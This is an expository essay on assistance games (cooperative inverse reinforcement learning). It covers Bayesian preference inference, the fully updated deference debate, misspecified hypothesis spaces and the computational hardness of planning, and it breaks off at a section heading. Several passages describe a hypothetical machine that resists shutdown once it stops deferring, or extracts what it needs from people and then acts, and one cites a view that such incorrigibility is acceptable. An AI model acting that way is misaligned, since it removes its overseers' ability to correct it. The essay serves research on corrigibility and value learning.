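# Difficulties for assistance games other than fully updated deference

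## How assistance games work and what setting the deference objection aside leaves

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together. The person's preferences determine the reward that both receive, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine has to infer them from what the person does while also being useful. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, then called CIRL after the paper's title, as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of making an autonomous system act on what people really want. Later researchers changed the name because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory, as the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a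 version in which the two players meet repeatedly and improve their strategies as they go.

The best-known objection to assistance games, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns a machine that has finished learning. Other difficulties arise while the machine is still learning, and they would remain even if that objection failed.

### Why leave a machine uncertain about its goal

Most AI design follows what Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the 2016 paper, calls the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argues that this is tolerable on a simulated Go board but untenable in the real world, where people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue the wrong part too, and has reason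 to act in advance against anyone who might interfere.

This worry dates back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure of the purpose they gave it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote him and mention King Midas. They also give an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

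An obvious repair is to have the machine learn the objective by watching people, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL algorithm assumes that a person's recorded behaviour was optimal or nearly so, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Used by itself, though, IRL has two flaws. One is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, and then adopts the reward it has inferred, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to correct by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward and having it treat observations as evidence about what that reward is.

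IRL's other, deeper flaw is that it assumes the person acts alone, with no thought of an observer. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her will behave differently. IRL doesn't model the teaching she might do, such as explaining a step or showing where she keeps the spare coffee, or the useful questions the robot might ask, such as what the button with the steam symbol is for.

Part of the answer existed before 2016. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an assistant that sees everything in its environment, including the person's actions, except the person's goal, which might be a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant shares the person's objective, keeps probabilities over the possible goals, and picks the action with the best expected result. Assistants of this kind substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like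 tests with human subjects and in a tool for finding folders on a desktop computer.

In this hidden-goal model, the person follows a fixed policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, so she is in effect part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a second player with choices of her own, which gives her a reason to teach.

### The parts of the game

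Formally, an assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states, *S*;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the assistant;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which the person has one, θ;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state, actions and θ, and which both players share;
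- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the person and the assistant both see the current state, both act, receive the same reward, and see what the other did. The world then moves to a new state and the process repeats. The person teaches and the assistant learns when a better-informed assistant would increase their shared reward, though no rule requires either to do so.

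Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, meaning its current probabilities over θ. Neither player needs any other information about what has happened so far to play optimally.

One of their examples shows how teaching arises. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ is equally likely at the start and hers is 0.51, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot that takes this as ordinary optimal behaviour concludes only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth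 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, she gives up 0.02 of immediate reward, but the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50 to her, which leaves her about four points better off overall.

The same example carries a warning. What two paperclips tell the robot depends on what it assumes about how she chooses.

### How the assistant learns from a choice

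The assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the belief before the action, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. P(action | θ) is the human model, the assistant's assumption about how likely a person with each possible θ is to take that action. The assistant learns about θ only through this term. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the term depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done in place of the action she took.

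The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality. It supposes that people tend to choose what is better for them and sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the formula. For a person choosing option *c* from a set of options,

P(*c* | θ) = exp(β · r(*c*; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(*c′*; θ))

where r(*c*; θ) is the reward of option *c* to a person with parameters θ and the sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the better option wins. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the two extremes: at β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows without limit the choices approach perfect rationality. The convention varies. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turn β upside down, so that zero stands for a perfectly rational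 person.

Psychologists and economists used this model before AI researchers did, and Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for it. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern has the greatest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

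The formula can cover a wide range of behaviour because the options need not be explicit. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody cared enough to line them up. Russell counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as behaviour in this sense, so the assistant is not limited to silent observation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models with people's comparisons of their outputs, still calls the formula the standard model of human decision-making, but proposes letting β vary with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

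A small example shows the arithmetic. An assistant orders food for someone and holds two hypotheses about her. If she "values pleasure", cake is worth 1 to her and fruit 0. If she "values health", fruit is worth 1 and cake 0. The assistant gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and assumes that β = 2. A person who values pleasure then chooses cake with probability

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

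and a person who values health chooses it with probability 0.12. She chooses cake. The probability that she values pleasure becomes

(0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

and a second cake raises it to

(0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) ≈ 0.98.

Each cake multiplies the assistant's odds in favour of pleasure by e², about 7.4, and each piece of fruit divides them by the same factor. One cake followed by one piece of fruit would return the odds to their starting value.

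To decide what to order, the assistant weights each dish's value by its current probabilities. After one cake, ordering cake has an expected value of 0.88 and ordering fruit 0.12. The assistant could also ask her first. Suppose she answers truthfully and the interruption lowers the value to her by 0.05. A truthful answer guarantees an order worth 1, so asking raises the order's expected value by 0.5 before any observation, when the assistant would otherwise be guessing, and by 0.12 after one cake. Both gains are larger than the loss from interrupting her, so the assistant asks. After two cakes the gain is only 0.02, so it orders cake without asking, though it still has a 2% doubt.

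### The deference objection

That last step is harmless when the choice is about dessert, but it can cause trouble when the machine is very powerful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace an assistant's willingness to defer to two sources: its uncertainty about what the person wants, and its assumption that she is good at choosing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the first source eventually stops producing deference. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose research centre is CHAI. A machine that expects no further evidence about θ can replace its spread of hypotheses with their average, and from then on it behaves exactly like a machine with a fixed goal. In Yudkowsky's account, this happens when more evidence is no longer worth seeking,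 which may be well short of certainty. The machine can also foresee this moment, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, extract what it still needs to know from people, and then act. The post's example is a machine set on filling the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Once people have told it the colour, it has no more use for their opinions.

Russell replies that this machine is certain of a terrible utility function, which could happen only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He argues that an assistant with a weak prior would converge gradually, and in the meantime would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that even a slightly wrong utility function might serve people well. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone now knows how to state will run out of useful evidence while its average estimate is still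 far from human values. Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human utility that can no longer be corrected.

### What setting the objection aside means

One can set the objection aside by granting that a machine that has learned the right utility need not keep deferring. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, takes this view in the discussion under the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*. He doubts the approach for other reasons, but does not find the deference problem very compelling. If those other doubts were resolved, he writes, maximising expected utility under the assistant's distribution "seems fine", even though the machine would prevent people from shutting it down. It would be "aligned but not corrigible", where a corrigible system is one that accepts correction.

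Yudkowsky conceded to Russell that a perfect learning rule would produce a perfect "Sovereign", a machine that does good on its own authority. His only complaint was that such a machine still could not be called corrigible. So both sides accept that an assistant that learned correctly would do well by people without deferring to them, but they disagree about whether it can learn correctly. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* likewise says that the fully updated machine's trouble comes from an error in its human model or in its prior over values.

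Granting Shah's point makes errors in the learning more serious. When a machine has learned the wrong thing, the usual remedy is for people to step in and correct it, but that remedy is unavailable once an assistant has stopped deferring.

### Four assumptions

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, told the podcast AXRP that assistance games are mainly an analytical tool, not a direct recipe for building a safe system. Used this way, the definition shows four assumptions that must hold for the learning to succeed. Each can fail even when the ones before it hold.

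1. **The right utility is among the hypotheses.** Bayes' rule moves probability around among the utilities that had some to begin with. If the person buys cake because her brother runs the bakery, neither "values pleasure" nor "values health" describes her, and no number of further orders will lead the assistant to a third possibility.

2. **The assistant can carry out the computation.** Two hypotheses and two dishes take a few lines of arithmetic. A general assistant would have to keep probabilities over a vast range of possible utilities and plan many steps ahead, allowing at each step for what it might learn from the person's response.

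3. **The human model is correct.** The figure of 0.88 rests on β = 2 and on the idea that her mistakes are random slips. If she takes the cake because it stands at the front of the counter, the same calculation will make the assistant steadily more confident of something false.

4. **There is one stable utility to find.** The game draws θ once and never changes it. Somebody who wants fruit when she plans her week and cake when the waiter arrives may not have a single θ at all, and neither may someone whose tastes shift over the years.

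Russell himself lists human irrationality, changing preferences and the conflicting interests of many people among the open research problems. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he said that assistance-game systems were still some distance from being a product people could buy instead of ChatGPT, and that a large part of the remaining work was understanding how real humans fall short of rationality.

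## Whether the right utility is among the hypotheses

Before an assistant observes anyone, its designers decide which utilities it can come to believe in, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If they leave out the person's own utility, the hypothesis space is called misspecified. The assistant can still learn, but any utility it comes to believe in will be wrong.

### Where belief settles when the truth is excluded

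Suppose the woman who buys cake because her brother runs the bakery does so on 70% of days and buys fruit from a stall on the rest. The assistant has the same two hypotheses, pleasure and health, at even odds, and still assumes that β = 2. Over 20 days she buys 14 cakes and 6 pieces of fruit. Each of the eight extra cakes multiplies the odds by e², which brings them to e¹⁶, or nearly nine million to one in favour of pleasure. The assistant is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and one that doesn't fit her choices very well, since a person who values pleasure would be expected to buy cake on 88% of days.

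This is how Bayesian learning behaves in general. In 1966 Berk, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior, which is the belief after the evidence has come in, ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when all of them are wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

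D(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = Σ P₀(x) · log( P₀(x) / P_θ(x) )

Here P₀(x) is how often the person takes action x, P_θ(x) is how often she would take it under hypothesis θ, and the sum runs over all the actions. The divergence is zero for a perfect forecast and large for a hypothesis that gives a low probability to actions she often takes. For the woman at the bakery, it is 0.12 under "values pleasure" and 0.92 under "values health". Each day's choice therefore raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of pleasure by the difference, 0.8, on average.

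The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and that the hypothesis space is not too complex. A real assistance game breaks the first assumption, because what a person does next depends on what has already happened, so the theorem is only a guide to what an assistant would do. Two hypotheses may also tie for closest. If the woman chose at random between cake and fruit, both hypotheses would be equally far from the truth, and the odds between them would rise and fall without ever settling. Berk gives an example in which belief likewise never converges.

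"Closest" here means closest in predicted behaviour. The formula contains no term for how well the woman would fare if the assistant acted on the hypothesis. The hypothesis that she values pleasure predicts her choices fairly well as long as she shops in her own town. But when she travels and the assistant orders her a cake from a stranger's shop, she gets something she never wanted.

### Leaving out something people care about

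The damage from an omission depends on how the missing item combines with the rest. Suppose an assistant has ten units to split between two goods, *a* and *b*, and each of its hypotheses concerns only the amount of *a*, with more always better. It puts all ten units into *a*. What this does to the person depends on her true utility:

| True utility | Best possible result | Result with ten units of *a* |
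|---|---|---|
| The sum, *a* + *b* | 10 | 10 |
| The sum of square roots, √*a* + √*b* | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| The smaller of *a* and *b* | 5 | 0 |

If the goods can replace each other perfectly, the omission does no harm. If each brings diminishing returns, she loses 29% of what she could have had. If she needs them together, like left and right shoes, she loses all of it.

Uncertainty doesn't protect her here. The assistant may have hundreds of hypotheses about how much *a* is worth and be very unsure which is right, but the same split is best under all of them. No answer she could give would change its choice, so it calculates that asking her has no value. From the start, long before it has learned all it can, the assistant lacks the caution that uncertainty was supposed to produce.

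In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for her, but it also uses up some of a limited resource. The robot keeps improving its objective in any way that stays within the limit. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the objective will have fallen to its lowest possible level, because lowering such an attribute always frees resources for an attribute the objective includes.

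Their main theorem says when this process is certain to push the person's utility below any level one cares to name. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on which attributes the designers included or how the robot optimises. The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the objective. Total value rises for a while and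 then falls below its starting level, and the same happens if they include any other pair instead.

The second condition matters because the theorem's losses can be unlimited only if something can get very bad, as health or safety can. In the square-root example, *b* cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 29%.

The theorem concerns a robot with one fixed objective, but it also applies to an assistant whose hypotheses all omit the same attribute. Once the assistant has finished learning, it maximises the average of its hypotheses, which omits that attribute too.

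The model allows two remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain on its objective would be a real gain, but it would have to do this for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this makes her better off if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision, and always works on the attributes she currently cares about most. The robot must also let her make the revisions.

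### How good is a nearly right utility?

Hardly anyone expects a hypothesis space to contain a person's exact utility, so it matters a lot how much people would lose if a machine maximised a slightly wrong one. According to the blog post at Astral Codex Ten, a machine would resist shutdown even if its utility function were only 0.1% different from the true one. Russell answers that such a machine would be good to have. If the prior rules out the true utility, U\*, but allows a slightly different one, U′, he takes a 0.1% difference to mean that maximising U′ gives people at least 99.9% of the utility that maximising U\* would have given them. He says this is probably far better than they could do unaided. Yudkowsky doesn't think any rule now known would get that close, and expects that maximising the utility the machine did learn would destroy everything people value.

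Russell's conclusion is hard to dispute given his definition, but it depends on two premises that he doesn't defend in the exchange. The hypothesis space has to contain a utility that is close in this sense, and the learning process has to select it even if a worse utility predicts behaviour slightly better.

A slightly wrong utility U′ is provably safe in one case. If it differs from U\* by at most δ on every outcome that the assistant can bring about, the outcome the assistant picks is at most 2δ worse than the best one, because it can overrate its pick by at most δ and underrate the best by at most δ. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every outcome. Consider again the person who needs *a* and *b* together, and suppose that people have always had plenty of *b*. The smaller amount has then always been *a*, so the hypothesis that only *a* matters has been exactly right. The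 assistant relies on it and turns all the *b* into *a*, which produces the outcome where the hypothesis is most wrong.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the reward function is wrong in only one state. An agent can wait at a stepping stone or try to move on to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The mistaken reward function is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives M/20. The best policy under this function is to stay at the stepping stone forever. The error is small compared with M but large compared with the average reward per step from pursuing the real goal, because the agent reaches that goal so rarely. A percentage error in the reward function is therefore a poor guide to the loss in results unless one knows what the error should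 be compared with.

Examples like these make Yudkowsky's worry reasonable, but they don't establish his claim, which covers every rule that anyone can now state. He offers no proof in the exchange, but says that if somebody states a rule clearly enough to mean anything, he will be able to show how it leads to disaster. Russell compares learning human values to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't think anybody has one. The comparison also makes the assistance game look somewhat better than it is, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and there is no such test for a utility function.

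### People's concepts and the machine's variables

The designers could at least have added the good *b* by name. Often the problem is that people value things as they conceive of them, while a machine's hypotheses have to be functions of the variables in its own model of the world.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what happens when the machine's model changes. An ontology, in his sense, is the model that an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. Suppose an agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as a matter of moving atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its goal no longer says which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

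De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model, and tests this on a very small case. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program searches for two translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict as well as possible what the other would predict about movements and sensor readings. In the best of ten runs, it matched the ends of the long corridor with the ends of the short one and split the middle position about evenly between the short corridor's two inner positions. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as intended. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. The test was also made easier by the two corridors being almost the same.

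John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that a mismatch exists even if neither side changes its model. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which they infer rather than directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. But the variable belongs to their own model of the world and may correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An assistant that adopts this person's model will predict the world badly, but a better model has no ghosts in it, which leaves that part of her utility undefined.

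Asking people to rank pictures of possible futures may not avoid the issue. Wentworth imagines a future in which a genocide is under way in a distant country. People will rank this future lower if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they probably won't notice the genocide. The machine may learn from these rankings to prefer unreported atrocities to reported ones.

Yudkowsky describes the same difficulty from the engineer's side. Programmers can write a function that rewards certain webcam images, but a photograph of paperclips held in front of the webcam might earn as much reward as real paperclips. They don't know how to make a learning system pursue the actual paperclips, which the system represents only as latent causes of its sense data.

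The problem isn't hopeless. Wentworth notes that some concepts, such as "tree", describe patterns that almost any good model would contain, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Where concepts don't match as well, an assistant could judge outcomes using models that people trust to track what they care about, much as a patient accepts a blood test she couldn't interpret herself. People would still have to decide which models to trust.

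### Broad priors and signs that nothing fits

Russell's remedy for a missing hypothesis is a weak prior, which gives some probability to a very wide range of utilities. Even a small probability helps. Suppose the assistant with ten units to divide gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the person needs *a* and *b* together, and 99% to the hypothesis that only *a* matters. Without asking, it would still put everything into *a*, for an expected value of 9.9. A truthful answer would raise the expected value to 9.95, so a question is now worth asking if it lowers the person's utility by less than 0.05.

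Hypothesis spaces can be very wide. *GRACE* (2025) uses language models to search for reward functions, written as computer programs, that explain an expert's behaviour, and a program can express almost any objective. But Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that in a more expressive space, some wrong hypothesis can more easily account for any single thing a person does, so a robot must see more behaviour before the misfit shows. They add that even complex models are not guaranteed to cover everything.

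Their own approach is to have the robot check whether any of its hypotheses fit by inferring the rationality parameter β along with θ, instead of fixing β in advance. The inferred β is high if some θ explains what the person did. If she seems to act almost at random under every θ, β is low, and the robot can stop and ask or ignore what it cannot interpret.

Bobu and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When twelve people showed it how to avoid the laptop, ten of the demonstrations led it to the right answer with high confidence. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which its model had no feature for, its belief stayed spread out and β stayed low, as intended. In a further study, twelve people physically corrected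 the arm as it moved. The robot that estimated β did significantly better than one with a fixed β when the correction concerned a missing feature, and about equally well otherwise. It did better because it learned less from corrections that its features couldn't explain, but it still didn't learn what people wanted in those cases.

The method failed when the person started in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot confidently concluded from them that the laptop was what mattered.

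The bakery example shows why such failures are hard to rule out. An assistant that infers β from the woman's purchases will estimate about 0.85 instead of 2, since a person who values pleasure with β = 0.85 buys cake 70% of the time. This estimate fits the data perfectly, so the assistant can't tell from her purchases whether she is a loyal sister or someone who loves cake but chooses carelessly.

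### Teaching the assistant a missing feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), the person guides the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its reward function. This took less data and generalised better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks whenever its estimate of β falls below a threshold.

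A system taught this way can still learn the wrong feature. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, put a cup next to the laptop and tried to teach several systems that only the laptop mattered. No system could learn this from the robot's movements, because moving away from one object also meant moving away from the other. When they kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of their systems learned roughly the right feature, but the earlier method of Bobu and Tomlin still could not. The researchers produced all the teaching examples themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would do.

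All of this takes effort from someone who knows what is missing, so researchers have begun to let language models suggest the features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model receives a demonstration and the robot's current estimate of the reward, names a feature that seems to be missing, and writes code to compute it. IRL then fits weights to the enlarged set, and the method compares the resulting predictions with the demonstrations and repeats the process. *FaST* (2025) prompts a language model for features that characterise the options in a set of preference data, and scores each option on each feature from 1 to 5. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a model generate reasons for choosing one option over another, group the reasons, and name the preference behind each group.

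These methods are a good way to address the omission of *b*. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what people care about, so they can supply many considerations that a designer would forget. They are less likely to supply facts particular to one person, such as that this customer's brother runs the bakery. And a method that judges features by how well they predict past choices will leave out any feature that has not yet affected a choice, such as *b* while there was plenty of it.

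Even when a feature is on the robot's list, the robot may not know whether a given person cares about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely across someone's demonstrations. The person may not care about such a feature, or may not have attended to it while showing the robot something else. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with twelve people, this slightly improved the learned reward, while new demonstrations without that explanation made it slightly worse. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which options to ask people to compare. Both methods assume that the right features are already among the candidates.

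*GUIDE* (2026) relaxes this assumption. It criticises an earlier system for relying on features that a language model made up from a general description of the subject, since these may not predict people's real decisions. *GUIDE*'s own questions can introduce new dimensions of preference, and people can answer in free text. The woman could type that she goes to the bakery for her brother's sake, if she knows this is her reason and thinks to mention it.

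## The computational cost of optimal assistance

An assistant whose hypothesis space contains the right utility still has to compute what to do. It must update its belief about θ whenever the person does something, and plan its own actions in light of how that belief will change. Updating is usually easier than planning. Computer scientists have proved that no fast method finds the best plan in every case, unless some widely held conjectures about computation are false.

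### Updating beliefs and planning ahead

When the possible utilities form a finite list, an update takes one multiplication for each of them. To find P(action | θ) under Boltzmann rationality, the assistant must also solve a planning problem for each utility. Each problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the planner sees the state of the world and knows the reward, and working backwards from the last step solves it quickly. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, put the running time at about K⁴ when there are at most K states, K actions and K steps.

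The computation needed for an update therefore grows in proportion to the number of utilities. Ten utilities are manageable, but twenty features with five possible weights each give 5²⁰ utilities, or about 10¹⁴.

Planning takes more computation because the assistant has to consider beliefs it doesn't hold yet. Suppose the assistant and the person each have five actions available. A three-step plan for the assistant needs an opening action, a second action for each of the five things the person might do, and a third for each of the 25 sequences of two things she might do. That makes 31 choices with five options each, so there are 5³¹ possible plans, or about 5 × 10²¹. Good algorithms discard most of these without examining them, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

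A common shortcut, Q_MDP, leaves out changes in belief. For each θ, the assistant calculates the value of each action as if it would know θ from the next step onwards. It then averages these values using its current belief and picks the action with the highest average. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) reports tests of Q_MDP in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. When the quickest route to the more likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, the assistant kept both goals reachable. It failed in the one problem where its beliefs about the goal were inaccurate.

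Under Q_MDP, an assistant has no reason to give up any reward for information. After one cake, the food-ordering assistant values ordering cake at 0.88 and asking at 0.95. If it can also wait a moment without losing reward, it values waiting at 1, because Q_MDP assumes that it will know θ by then. So the assistant waits, and a moment later the same calculation leads it to wait again.

In one kind of game, nothing is lost by ignoring this. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, suppose that the person announces her whole reward function at some random moment, with probability *p* at each step, and that the assistant can learn nothing earlier. Until the announcement, its best policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP with the reward

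R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V\*(s)]

Here E[R(s)] is the average reward of state *s* over the possible reward functions, and E[V\*(s)] is the average of the most reward the assistant could get from *s* onwards if it knew which function was right. The assistant does what looks good on average while favouring states from which it could still do well after learning the right function. This works because the assistant's actions don't affect what it learns or when. In most assistance games they do, since people answer its questions and react to what it does.

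### Turning the game into a POMDP

The standard model for planning with hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner cannot see the whole state, but it receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a probability distribution over possible states. If the person followed a fixed rule, as in the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, assistance would fit the POMDP model directly, with her θ as the hidden part of the state and her actions as the observations.

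In an assistance game, though, she is a second planner with different information, and the general problem with two such planners is far harder. Its known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game can do better, by imagining a coordinator who directs both players:

1. The coordinator sees the state of the world and everything both players do, but not θ.
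2. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a decision rule, which is a table listing one action for every possible θ.
3. The person looks up her own θ in the table and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator sees what she did and rules out every θ for which the table lists something else.
5. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator issues new instructions.

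The coordinator is a single planner facing a POMDP, and its best plan gives the best pair of strategies for the two players. The hidden state is just the world state and θ, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. In the general two-planner problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player has seen so far.

The price is a huge number of actions. In the cooking example of Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a single action of the coordinator is "the person makes bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot makes bread". If the person has |A_H| actions, the assistant has |A_R| and there are |Θ| utilities, the coordinator has

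|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

actions to choose from. With five actions each and ten utilities, that is 5¹¹, or nearly 49 million, at every step.

### How hard POMDPs are

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. These include every problem in the better-known class NP, so an efficient algorithm for POMDPs (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would prove that P = NP.

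Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't remove the difficulty. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that unless P = PSPACE, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible value on every POMDP. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that when a POMDP runs forever with discounted rewards, no algorithm, however slow, can always decide whether some plan reaches a given value.

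These results cover all POMDPs. Fern and colleagues proved that the special case of helping a person is no easier, even if the world itself is deterministic. In their proof, the person's hidden goal is to make one clause of a logical formula true. She sets some of the variables at random and the assistant sets the others. The assistant can be sure of succeeding only if the whole formula has a property that is PSPACE-complete to check. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

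In a much easier setting, the person is competent, accepts any help that suits her and ignores the rest at no loss. An assistant that never plans ahead then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal from the start. For one version of this assistant, the number of missed chances to help grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible goals, so going from a thousand goals to a million roughly doubles it. Planning matters much more when unwanted help does damage.

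Another way to make planning tractable is to assume that observations are informative. Dobson and colleagues call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule can guess the hidden state from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For any fixed ρ, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. But the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, and ρ can be tiny in an assistance game. If a person has five possible actions and a million possible utilities, then averaged over the utilities, no rule for guessing her utility from one action can succeed more than five times in a million. ρ can be no higher than that, which makes the exponent too large for the guarantee to be useful.

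At the other extreme, if only two reward functions are possible, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1. Golowich and colleagues point out that planning is then straightforward, since one can work out the best action at closely spaced values of that number. Russell recommends a broad prior to guard against missing hypotheses, but every utility the designers add makes it harder to plan well.

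### An exponential saving

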